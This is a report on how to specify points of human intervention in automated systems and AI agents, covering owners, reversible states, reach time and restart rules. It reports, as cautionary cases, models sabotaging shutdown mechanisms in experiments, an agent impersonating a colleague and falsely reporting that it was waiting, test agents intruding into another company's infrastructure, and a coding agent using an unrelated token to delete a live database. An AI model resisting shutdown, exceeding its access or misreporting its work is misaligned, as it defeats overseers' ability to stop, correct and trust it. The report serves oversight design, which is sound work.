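# How to specify a point of human intervention in an automated system: owner, reversible states, disagreement procedure and reach time

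## What a specified intervention point contains

Human oversight of an automated system means that people watch what the system does and step in when it goes wrong. The system may be an escalator, a chemical plant, an insulin pump or an AI agent, which is a language model connected to tools (a browser, a file system, a payment service) so that it can carry out a task over many steps. An intervention point is a defined place where a person can stop, pause, change or take over what the system does. The idea is old, and *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how institutions halt running machines, cites an American statute of 1893 that required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control the train's speed. More recent rules, such as Article 14 of the EU AI Act, require human oversight of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk.

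A specified intervention point names an owner, the states that can be reversed, a procedure for disagreement and a reach time. For example, a company that runs an agent to pay suppliers might write down the following. The duty engineer on the payments desk must suspend outgoing transfers when an alarm reports duplicate invoices. The desk can cancel transfers until the bank collects them at 17:00. If the sales director objects, the suspension stands until the finance director rules. Transfers stop within ten minutes of the alarm. An auditor can test each of these sentences, most simply by setting off the alarm at an inconvenient hour and timing the response. By contrast, the statement "a human oversees the system" fits almost any arrangement, from an engineer with a dashboard open on a second screen to a control room that rehearses its shutdown every month.

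Loose oversight can be worse than none. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

### The four main fields

The owner is the named person or staffed role with the duty, authority and means to intervene at that point. Authority and means without duty can fail badly, as they did in an accident Perez describes. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Any of them could have pressed the marked stop button, but none had a duty to, and a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. The man died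 ten days later. In July, after the transit authority had run a campaign urging riders to use the buttons, the same escalator trapped another person, and someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents cannot establish that the campaign caused the faster response, but they show how much the time to a stop can vary on one machine.

A reversible state is one from which people can bring the system and its effects back to an acceptable condition within a stated time and cost. The effects are harder to restore than the system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. Logged in as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.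 Restoring the agent to an earlier checkpoint would have left the renamed account in the company's directory. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of 95 failed runs from public collections. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have repeated. These counts are rough because a language model annotated the runs.

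The disagreement procedure is a rule, fixed in advance, that sets whose decision stands when overseers disagree with each other or with the system, and what the system does until the disagreement is settled. A large public dispute of this kind began on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, citing a demonstrated way around their safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known. It still complied, and withdrew the models from everyone because it could not sort users by nationality. Perez saw the dispute as mainly about who should have the final say on the models' safety. The same question arises in a hospital when a radiologist and a diagnostic program read a scan differently, and there it may have to be answered within minutes.

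Reach time is the time from the trigger until the intervention has taken effect and the system is in the named safe state. The trigger is the signal or condition on which the owner has to act. Four moments define all the intervals: the problem starts (t₀), the trigger appears (t₁), the system arrives in its safe state (t₂), and the system leaves its last reversible state (t₃). Then:

- detection delay = t₁ − t₀
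- reach time = t₂ − t₁
- time available = t₃ − t₁
- time margin = time available − reach time = t₃ − t₂

In the payments example, suppose the agent starts duplicating invoices at 15:50, the alarm sounds at 16:40, the engineer has the transfers suspended by 16:50, and the bank collects at 17:00. The detection delay is 50 minutes, the reach time 10, the time available 20 and the margin 10. If the alarm sounds at 16:55 instead, the engineer still takes 10 minutes, but the time available is only five, so the margin is minus five. An organisation can therefore meet its reach-time target in every drill and still lose the money, because the reach time doesn't include the detection delay, which reduces the time available.

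The four-field form is not a published standard under these names, and "reach time" is not an established term. Several trades use similar measures, but most cover only part of the same interval. In on-call computer operations, time to acknowledge ends when somebody confirms having seen the alert. In research on automated driving, takeover time ends when the driver has resumed control. For machinery and vehicles, stopping time starts only at the stop command. Response time has no single meaning and often ends when the responder begins to act. A team that acknowledges alerts within two minutes may need another twenty to make the system safe, and reach time includes those twenty minutes because it runs until the system is in a safe state.

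Part of that interval cannot be shortened. Perez observes that the physics of braking sets the time a train needs to stop, and that regulators instead control operating conditions through speed limits and minimum distances between trains. In this report's terms, a longer distance between trains increases the time available but does not change the reach time.

### The supporting fields

A trigger has to appear early enough to be useful, and the visible failure usually comes too late. In the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the median fault entered 18% of the way through, and the median gap between fault and symptom was 67% of the run. An agent or tool flagged some deviation in 31% of the runs, but no response in those runs removed the faulty state. Some faults also have no single moment that would justify an alarm. Perez gives the example of an assistant that drifts beyond its task one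 reasonable step at a time. A trigger for that drift has to detect the accumulated pattern.

The permitted action is what the owner may do at the intervention point, such as rejecting one output, pausing the run, cutting off a tool or shutting everything down. For AI agents, Perez distinguishes a hard stop, which revokes the system's identity and authorisations, from a soft stop, which withdraws permissions or access to tools. A specification should name the action because an owner with authority over a single output may have none over the service that produced it.

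The safe state is the condition in which an intervention must leave the system. Switching the system off often does not achieve this. An abrupt halt at a chemical plant can release heat and pressure that the running process was controlling, so operators shut the plant down in a set order. Air traffic control cannot pause its aircraft, and Gaube and colleagues note that many control organisations keep basic backup systems with just enough function for every aircraft to land. Halting an AI agent presents a less dramatic version of the problem, because the tasks it has scheduled and the instructions it has sent remain active afterwards.

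A specified intervention point also includes a default, which is what the system does if nobody answers. Automated insulin pumps, for example, adjust the basal dose while the wearer sleeps. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight of such a pump with the wearer as the main overseer and alarms that grow louder, but their description does not cover what should happen if the wearer sleeps through the alarms. The default matters because it is ordinary for an owner to be asleep, in a meeting or working on another incident.

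The restart rule states who may put the system back into operation and on what evidence. In the Anthropic case, access returned in stages, ending with global redeployment on 1 July, after the company trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass. According to Perez, current provisions for stopping AI almost entirely neglect this kind of structured reopening. Without a restart rule, the person under the most pressure to resume work will probably decide when the problem is over.

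### Approval, supervision and review

An intervention point can sit before an action, during it or after it, and its position decides which fields carry the load.

With approval, the system proposes an action and waits. If waiting is harmless, the system is already in a safe state, and reach time hardly matters. The owner and the default matter a great deal. A request that expires unanswered should normally count as a refusal; if the system goes ahead after a timeout, the arrangement is supervision rather than approval. A well-known weakness of approval, described by Manheim and Homewood (2025) in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, is that a person's job may be to approve a decision the computer has in effect already made, which gives an automated process a veneer of human oversight. They accept that an approver can exercise real control, but they want a substantive argument that the particular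 design achieves it, which the label "human in the loop" does not provide.

With supervision, the system goes on acting while a person watches or stands by for an alarm. The time each step takes therefore matters, and the trigger, the reversible states, the safe state and the reach time must fit together. This is not always possible. Perez imagines an agent that liquidates an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. The time margin is then negative under any staffing plan, so the designer has to hold each trade for approval, build in a delay or cap what the agent may sell. Manheim and Homewood give the similar example of automated fuel-injector pumps, which work too quickly for any human check. Engineers control them through limits they have defined and programmed beforehand, which works because the system is narrow and well understood.

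In a review, a person examines what the system has already done. Review cannot prevent the action, so its value depends on which effects people can still repair and whether the reviewer has authority to change the system for next time. The intervals between reviews are long. In worked examples by Gaube and colleagues, hospital teams review the aggregate performance of a scan-reading program weekly or monthly, and clinicians review insulin-pump data every quarter.

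Authors use "control" and "oversight" differently. Manheim and Homewood call the whole field "supervision" and divide it into "control", meaning operational measures before or during operation, and "oversight", meaning later examination or policy and governance. They add that oversight meant to prevent harm needs control behind it, because an anomaly alert prevents harm only if somebody can act on it. They also show that the same arrangement can be either one. A quality inspector at the end of an automated production line is part of the process if the system's boundary includes the inspector, and an outside check on it otherwise. A specification should therefore draw the boundary first, because the same inspector both approves goods before shipment and reviews them after manufacture, and the list of reversible states differs between these two roles.

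### The nearest published forms

Two recent publications come close to the form described here. One is a template by Gaube and colleagues with three parts, which cover the task and the AI system; the people, technology and organisation that oversee them; and the process of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. Users fill in the oversight parts separately for real-time overseers, for those who watch performance across many cases, and for compliance staff. The seminar group tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the group found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the matter to the other.

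Perez's scheme has four dimensions. Technical affordances are the stops that are materially possible, including what someone can stop, where, how quickly and with what collateral harm. Interruption authority is the power to stop, including the conditions on it and the objections it can override. Epistemic triggers are the evidence sufficient to justify a stop, and epistemic standing determines whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting one. Perez also applied the theory to about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, using two language models to code them. Roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents retained were coded as having no stop. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and agentic systems.

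| Field | Template of Gaube and colleagues | Four dimensions of Perez |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Included: competence, authority (such as the ability to halt), responsibilities | Partly: who may stop, and whose knowledge counts; no separate item for the duty to act |
| Trigger | Included: signals and decision thresholds | Included: epistemic triggers |
| Permitted action | Included: types of intervention | Included: what can be stopped, and by whom |
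| Reversible states | Absent | Absent; collateral harm from the stop is included |
| Safe state | Absent | No separate item; sequenced shutdown comes under a separate typology |
| Disagreement procedure | Partly: escalation, without a rule for who prevails | Partly: "against whose objection", and procedures for contesting a stop |
| Default if nobody answers | Absent | Absent |
| Reach time | Absent; frequency of monitoring and intervention only | Partly: "how quickly", without a target |
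| Restart rule | Absent | Outside the four; Perez treats reopening conditions separately |

The template's time entries are the closest it comes to specifying a reach time, but they don't set one. Gaube and colleagues recognise in their framework that the delay between a warning sign and a failure limits what an overseer can do. Yet the time entries cover only whether people monitor and intervene continuously, on a schedule or in response to an event. The four worked examples do the same. Monitoring in air traffic control is "continuous and real-time", and a radiologist's interventions are "immediate and case-specific". Neither phrase gives an auditor a number to check. The radiology example mentions turnaround targets, but these apply to the hospital's reports on scans, not to correcting the program. The example also lists delayed escalation as a risk when the program and the radiologist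 conflict, and a time limit is the obvious remedy.

The template is still useful despite these gaps. Its entries are meant as illustrations that users may add to, and it covers training, competence and organisational constraints far more fully than the four fields do. A team that has already completed it could add the missing rows and keep the rest.

### Where deployed agents have their intervention points

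*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that 68% of deployed AI agents run at most ten steps before a person intervenes. The researchers collected 306 survey responses between late July and the end of October 2025, kept the 86 about systems in production or pilot use, and separately interviewed 20 teams. Sixty respondents answered the question about steps, so 68% is about 41 systems. In 47% of the sixty cases, the agent ran fewer than five steps. The abstract gives the threshold as ten steps or fewer, but the body of the paper uses fewer than ten. Respondents probably came disproportionately from the researchers' professional networks, and Pan and colleagues advise against reading the results as fixed prevalence estimates.

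Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had their agents follow a predefined workflow. One team built an agent that recommends repairs to running software. Engineers approve the repairs by carrying them out themselves, so the agent cannot act alone. Another agent could write bug reports but could not act on the production system. Some teams had a second model score its confidence in each output, sent the low-scoring outputs to experts, and checked a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so inside a sealed test environment with automatic checks.

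Waiting for human approval is practical in many of these settings because most users can tolerate a delay. Of 53 survey respondents, 66% could tolerate response times of minutes or longer. Exceptions include agents that hold spoken conversations, where pausing for approval would end the call.

A step limit is a crude way to place intervention points, though. Steps have no fixed duration, so the 68% figure can't be converted into a reach time, and ten searches of a document store may matter less than one payment. The agent that renamed its account took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Wang and colleagues counted only two, the renaming and the message to the wrong person, that changed anything outside the agent. A pause after every tenth action would have required a reviewer to check for deviations nine times among mostly harmless entries. A single approval point on changes to the user directory would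 have let a person review the renaming before it happened.

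## Naming the person who may and must intervene

A specification can assign a job to a role, as in "the duty engineer suspends outgoing transfers", without showing that whoever holds the role can do the job at three on a Sunday morning. To be able to do it, the owner needs five things: a duty to intervene, which makes inaction a failure at work; authority to act without asking first; access to the accounts, keys or buttons that carry out the permitted action; the knowledge to recognise the trigger and pick the right response; and presence at the desk, or within reach of it, during every hour the system runs.

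A person can have some of the duty, authority, access and knowledge needed to stop a system without having all four. A new engineer on the payments desk may have the duty and the authority but still be waiting for a login. The software vendor's technician may have a login and understand the system better than anyone, but stopping it is not his job.

The EU AI Act covers part of this list. It requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). For recruitment software, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers a compliance questionnaire with entries for who is responsible for oversight, at which stages they exercise it, and what information they receive in each case.

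### Four conditions and how to check them

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) assume that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and hold that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions are met.

- **Causal power** is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a program that ranks university applicants it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking. A broken stop button gives no causal power, and neither does a right to object in an organisation that ignores objections.
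- **Epistemic access** is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, which interventions exist and what each would cause. The overseer can be ignorant of some things as long as they know enough to reduce the risk.
- **Self-control** is the ability to choose any available course of action and follow through with it. Severe lack of sleep can remove it, and so can a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.
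- **Fitting intentions** means wanting to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other interests. An overseer who is unwilling to make the effort fails this condition even with the other three in place.

They hold that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. They therefore summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

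An auditor can turn each condition into a question and a test:

| Condition | Question | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can this person bring the system to its safe state with their own account and nobody's help? | Ask them to do it, at an hour they did not choose |
| Epistemic access | Can they tell a real fault from a false alarm using only what their screen shows? | Mix known faults into normal cases and count how many they catch |
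| Self-control | Can they still pay attention and act at the end of a shift? | Compare the catch rate in the first and last hours; check rest periods and other duties |
| Fitting intentions | Do they lose anything by stopping the system? | Read their targets and bonus terms; find out what happened to the last person who stopped it |

The tests need a pass mark, which the definition does not supply. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately leave open how much is required, because a factory robot and an admissions program need different amounts. Each organisation has to decide for itself whether catching nine out of ten inserted faults is enough. The definition also rests on conceptual argument rather than experiment, so meeting all four conditions does not guarantee any particular rate of prevented harm.

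Sterz and colleagues also list sixteen factors that help or hinder overseers, and training is the only one they expect to help with all four conditions. Role conflict damages overseers' intentions. A personnel manager who must both correct unfairness and invite only the best candidates has a reason to leave the ranking alone when correcting it means inviting people who look less suitable. The obvious remedy is to give the fairness duty to somebody without a hiring target. Accountability can help or hinder. Having to explain decisions may make overseers more attentive, but if they must file a report only when they override the system, some will stop overriding it.

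The definition takes for granted that somebody already holds the oversight role, so the duty to intervene needs its own entry in a specification.

### Anyone, a trained role, or several bodies

Anyone present could stop the escalator at Davis station. In the February accident, about twelve people walked past the trapped man before somebody called 911 roughly 18 minutes after the fall, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*. Perez adds that two riders pulled at the man briefly and moved on. A working stop button was close by, but the video cannot show whether they noticed it or thought they were allowed to press it. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that in the July accident, the person ahead of the trapped woman pressed the button and she escaped with a hand injury.

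Letting anyone stop a machine works best when the danger is obvious and a needless stop does little harm. Even on escalators, a needless stop may not be harmless, because an abrupt halt can throw riders off their feet. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its stop buttons because it feared pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. When anyone can stop a machine, it is also hard to trace a stop, or a failure to stop, to a particular person.

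With AI agents, someone may also impersonate the owner. In a case Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had copied the owner's display name. One way to limit this risk is to let anyone pause the agent but require proof of identity for deletion, transfer of control and restart. A physical device also needs a stop that works without an account. Perez imagines an agent overheating a connected oven while the only person at home is a child who has no login.

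A chemical plant has to shut down in a set order, so the authority to stop it belongs to a trained role. US federal law assigns emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". Other employees, even if they see the danger first, may only refuse work that they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them. California gave refinery employees more authority after a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012. According to Perez, refineries there must guarantee every employee the authority to recommend a shutdown, and the operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one.

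The same division of labour worked at San Francisco's Civic Center station when a man entered the trackway. According to BART, the regional rail agency, riders along the whole platform waved their arms at an oncoming train. The train operator saw them and hit the emergency stop, and the train halted one car into the station, several car lengths from the man. The train operator was the owner of the intervention, and the riders' waving was the trigger. This arrangement depends on the people who see the danger being able to alert the person who can act, quickly and clearly.

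Training and a mandate still don't guarantee that someone will intervene. Highly trained pilots are supposed to abandon an unstable landing approach and go around, but a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation project cited by Perez found that only about 3% of unstable approaches end that way. An audit of a trained role should therefore check what its holders did in past cases as well as their certificates.

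Authority to stop an AI agent is often divided among the developer, the company deploying it and the infrastructure operator. Each can stop part of the system, but Perez argues that none can stop all of it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could protect its own machines, but someone at OpenAI had to deal with the agents themselves.

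*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much of the system one organisation controls. An organisation that governs every agent can act on all of them alone. In an environment shared under agreed rules, no participant can do this, and on the open internet no central authority governs the agents. In either shared setting, an organisation should name an owner for the part it controls, list contacts for the rest, and make one person responsible for calling those contacts.

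Authority can be divided inside a single organisation too. In a hiring example by Gaube and colleagues, software transcribes applicants' videos and evaluates their suitability. One risk is that the transcription makes more errors for some accents and dialects. Overseers of individual cases can ignore the evaluation and judge the applicant themselves. Compliance staff and those who watch results across groups can each stop the evaluation module. All of them have instructions to use their training and discretion, and to report problems to the other layers of oversight.

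The diffusion of responsibility that the researchers identified in this example was a risk they spotted while filling in their template, not a failure they observed. A rise in errors for one accent, for instance, could lead each of the two overseers to report it to the other and wait. Gaube and colleagues call for clearer roles and accountability. A specification could provide them by stating that the group-level overseer *must* stop the module when errors for any group exceed a set rate, and that the compliance officer *may* stop it at any time. Several people can hold permission to stop a system, but one of them at a time should hold the duty. (If the two then differ over whether to stop, they need a disagreement procedure.)

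### Hours, calls and alerts

Keeping one owner on duty at all times for an agent that runs day and night takes about five full-time employees. One engineer working 40 hours covers less than a quarter of the 168-hour week, so full coverage takes 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people before leave. If each is away for eight weeks a year because of holidays, illness and training, the figure rises to 4.2 × 52 ÷ 44, or about five. A fifteen-minute handover at each of 21 weekly shift changes brings it to 5.1, so a team of five is slightly short.

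Many organisations will instead put people on call. If two contacts each answer 90% of alarms, and their misses are independent, both miss an alarm with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so somebody answers 99% of the time.

The second call adds a delay. If the desk waits up to five minutes for an answer and the suspension takes another five, the first contact finishes within ten minutes of the alarm and the second within fifteen. In the payments example, 90% of alarms meet the ten-minute target, 9% get a late response and 1% get no response, so the default applies. Calling both people at once removes the extra wait, but each may assume that the other has answered. A simple rule is that the first person to acknowledge the alarm becomes the owner.

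The 99% also depends heavily on the two engineers' absences being independent. If they are at the same company dinner, or on the same failed phone network, they will both miss the alarm. If shared causes account for half of each person's absences, the chance of reaching at least one of them falls to about 94.7%. At three alarms a week, about eight would go unanswered each year instead of one or two.

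An owner who answers every call can still have too much to do. The load is the number of alerts an hour multiplied by the minutes each one takes, divided by 60. Twelve alerts an hour at four minutes each take up 48 minutes, a load of 80%. That looks manageable until alerts arrive together. In the simplest model of a queue, where alerts arrive at random, one person handles them in order and handling times vary widely (exponentially, in the mathematical model), the average wait before the owner starts on an alert is:

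wait = minutes per alert × load ÷ (1 − load)

| Alerts per hour, four minutes each | Load | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 67% | 8 minutes |
| 12 | 80% | 16 minutes |
| 14 | 93% | 56 minutes |
| 15 or more | 100% or more | The backlog keeps growing |

These waits are part of the reach time. An owner at 80% load will miss a ten-minute target on many alerts even if each takes only four minutes to resolve. Real waits are often longer than the model predicts because one fault can set off many alerts. A team can reduce the load by adding owners, running fewer agents or removing alerts that never lead to action. An owner who is asked to work faster will spend less time on each alert but may also notice fewer faults.

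### How ownership becomes nominal

The named owner may have lost the ability to intervene, or never had it. Missing permissions are the easiest fault to find, because the owner can test for them by trying the stop. A subtler fault occurs with AI agents when the only "stop" is an instruction that the agent itself has to follow. Perez describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, first published in 2025, that ran more than 100,000 trials across thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. Most resisted more often when the researchers moved that instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model.

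The tasks were artificial, and Perez cautions that they show what models can do rather than how often they do it in normal use. In another group's benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios, models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time. Either rate is too high if the owner can stop the agent only by asking it. The owner needs a control outside the agent that the owner can operate and the agent cannot change, such as a way to revoke the agent's credentials or cut its connection.

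Owners may also lack information that only the developer has. In a review that Perez cites, Staufer and colleagues examined thirty deployed agents and found no internal safety results disclosed for 25 of them, and no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. A company buying such an agent could make disclosure a condition of purchase. It could also run its own fault tests before naming an owner.

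Approval fatigue sets in when people have to approve so many requests that they stop reading them closely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, link it to users having to do their own work while judging whether each of an agent's steps is accurate and safe and what might follow from it. The agent that renamed its account averaged about one action every 13 seconds, so an overseer who had to approve each one would have had no time for anything else. Mitchell and colleagues argue a position based on other people's research and users' own reports, so their paper is better evidence for how approval fatigue arises than for how common it is.

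They propose adding friction at selected points, so that the person has to think before a consequential action goes ahead. The system should also make fewer requests overall, or the friction will only add to the person's load. Sterz and colleagues describe one way to choose which cases need a person. The system proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system proceeds, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. For certain classification tasks, limiting people to that set made the joint decisions more accurate, although this does not transfer easily to an agent with an open-ended choice of actions. Reviewers can also form their own view before they see the system's answer. This reduces the answer's influence on them, but similar measures have made users like the system less.

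Skill loss is slower and harder to notice. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and report that experienced programmers overseeing coding agents take shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. The effect may be worse with better systems. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites a study of AI-assisted recruiting in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones with higher-quality AI. The study's explanation was that they had become less attentive. An organisation that upgrades its system should therefore retest the owner.

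Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognise their own fatigue and keeping up their skill in the underlying task. For example, a payments engineer might process a batch of invoices by hand every month. Sterz and colleagues say that showing overseers system errors during training can help them recognise errors later, but they find the evidence for such measures inconsistent. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), based on workshops in which participants helped design oversight work, recommends giving overseers stimulating tasks and autonomy, which supports self-control more directly than telling a bored person to concentrate.

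A nominal owner may still be blamed as the person nearest to a failure, even if they had little power to prevent it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can become scapegoats for designers and organisations. Under Sterz and colleagues' definition, a person who lacks causal power, sufficient knowledge or self-control is not morally responsible for the outcome, regardless of their job description.

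In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. This does not show how an employer or a court would assign blame after a real crash.

When one person has the duty to intervene and another has the power, one of them should have both. For example, if the duty engineer cannot suspend transfers without the finance director's password, the company should either give the engineer that access or name the finance director as the owner and put the director on the night rota.

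## Listing which states can be undone and where the system must be left

An owner with a working stop control still has to know what a stop will achieve. At 16:50 the duty engineer on the payments desk can cancel a duplicate transfer. At 17:05, after the bank has collected it, the engineer can only ask the supplier to send the money back. A specification should record that difference in advance, and the work takes four steps:

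1. List the system's states and the actions that lead from one to another. Start from what the system's accounts and credentials permit, because a list of its intended tasks will leave out the accidents.
2. For each action, write down whether anyone can undo it, who that is, how long it takes and what it costs.
3. Trace every path from normal operation to a harm, and mark the last reversible state on it.
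4. Put the intervention point before the system leaves that state.

For the payments agent, with invented figures, the list might begin like this:

| Action by the agent | Way back | Who | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queues a duplicate transfer | Cancel it | Payments desk | 20 minutes | None |
| Lets the bank collect the duplicate | Ask for a refund | Supplier | Up to 10 days | €40 of staff time |
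| Changes a supplier's record | Restore the earlier version | Payments desk | 5 minutes | None |
| Emails bank details to the wrong supplier | None | Nobody | – | – |

The "who" column needs particular care. The desk controls its own queue, but a refund depends on a supplier who may be slow, unwilling or bankrupt.

### Finding the last reversible state

A state is reversible within time t and cost c if named people can bring the system from that state to an acceptable one through a series of actions that takes at most t and costs at most c in total. Without these two limits, the definition would exclude few states, because a company with enough time and money can recover from most of them.

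Backward reachability is a method for finding all the reversible states. It starts from the acceptable states and works outwards:

- R₀ = A
- Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ, plus every state in which a person has an action that leads into Rₖ *whatever the system does in the meantime*

Each round adds the states that are one human action further from safety. The analyst adds up time and cost along the way, discards any route that exceeds t or c, and stops when a round adds nothing new. Applied to the duplicate transfer, the states and the routes back look like this:

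```
A  payments correct
|     agent queues a duplicate
v
B  duplicate in queue    -- desk cancels: 20 min, no cost --> A
|     bank collects at 17:00
v
C  supplier has money    -- supplier refunds: 10 days, €40 --> A
|     supplier goes bankrupt
v
D  money lost               (no way back)
```

With limits of one day and €100, the first round adds B to the reversible states, and C fails because the refund takes too long. B is the last reversible state, so the intervention point has to come before the bank's collection. If the company allows a month, C also becomes reversible, provided the company can count on the supplier to pay. The limits therefore determine where the intervention point goes, and the person who would bear the loss should agree to them.

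The condition "whatever the system does in the meantime" is easy to overlook. If the desk begins a 20-minute cancellation at 16:50, the bank collects the money at 17:00, before the cancellation is finished. The engineer has to suspend all transfers first, which holds the system in state B, and can then cancel the duplicates without rushing.

The misdirected email is different because a single action takes the system from normal operation to a state that cannot be undone. Normal operation is the last reversible state, so an alarm after the email is sent cannot help. The company can require approval before the agent sends bank details, or it can add a reversible state by holding outgoing mail for fifteen minutes.

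Engineers apply the same method to physical systems, where position and speed vary continuously. Matni and Oishi, in *Reachability analysis for continuous systems under shared control*, a 2009 conference paper, extended it to machines that a person and an automatic controller steer together. They repeated the calculation under three assumptions about the person, who may work against the automation, leave the controls alone or help. The results sort the machine's states into four groups, which form a chain:

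```
safe <--> marginally safe <--> recoverably safe --> unsafe
```

In a safe state, the automation can cope even if a person pushes the wrong way, provided the push stays within a chosen limit. In a marginally safe state, it can cope as long as the person does nothing harmful. In a recoverably safe state, the automation will fail unless a person acts.

Their simplest example is an object at position 4 moving at speed 3 towards a limit at position 5. The automation can brake at a rate of 3, so the object needs 3² ÷ (2 × 3) = 1.5 units to stop and ends at 5.5, past the limit. If the person brakes equally hard, the combined rate is 6 and the object stops after 0.75 units, at 4.75, so the starting state is recoverably safe. But this calculation assumes that the person's help arrives at once. If the units are metres and seconds, the person would have to start braking within about 0.18 seconds,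 which is shorter than a typical human reaction time. An analyst using this method to specify an intervention point should include the person's delay in the model. Otherwise, the model will classify some states as recoverable when nobody could recover them in practice.

The person also has to know which group the current state belongs to. Matni and Oishi applied their method to an incident in which a flight crew accidentally switched an airliner into a semi-automatic mode during a manual landing. The mode restricted what the pilots could safely do, and they didn't know it. When they pulled up to abort the landing, the aircraft climbed too quickly and stalled. Matni and Oishi used the calculated groups to decide what a cockpit display must show.

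### Undoing, compensating and halting

Undoing an action restores the earlier state, as when the desk cancels a queued transfer or reverts a file to an old version. Compensating for an action offsets its effect with a further action, such as a refund, a replacement order or a message correcting the first one. Compensation usually needs someone else's cooperation and may cover only part of the loss. For example, a refund returns the duplicate payment but not the overdraft fee the company paid while it waited.

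Halting a system prevents further changes but does not undo those already made. In one of Perez's scenarios, a misaligned agent diverts electricity from desalination plants to its own computation. After someone stops the agent, the plants take days to regain capacity, and the population has no other water supply in the meantime.

A specification should state which of these each entry relies on and whether a compensated state is acceptable. A corrected price list probably is, but a corrected medical result may not be if the patient has already begun treatment based on the first one.

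Restoring an AI agent to an earlier state can cause further damage. Wang and colleagues cite research in which agents restored from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent's state, could repeat payments they had already made. Conventional software prevents this with an idempotence key, a label that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request. But a language model writes its request afresh each time, so a key computed from the original wording may not match the new one. A payments company could instead compute the key from the invoice number, outside the model, and have ordinary software check a log of completed transfers before each payment.

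Wang and colleagues could not measure how often such repetition happens. In 92 of the 95 failed runs they examined, no action touched a shared or outside system, so their count of runs where restoring the agent would have been enough is a poor guide to agents that spend money or send mail.

### The deletion at PocketOS

In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicle records. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to Friday 24 April. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published a timeline in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* while the data was still missing.

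The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, which developers use for tests, when it found a credential that did not match. It looked for another and found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deleting storage volumes. The agent made a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider, and deleted the volume that held the live data. This took nine seconds. It also deleted the volume's backups, which were stored on the same volume.

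Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but by then it was too late to prevent the deletion. PocketOS restored the newest backup he could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, renters arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

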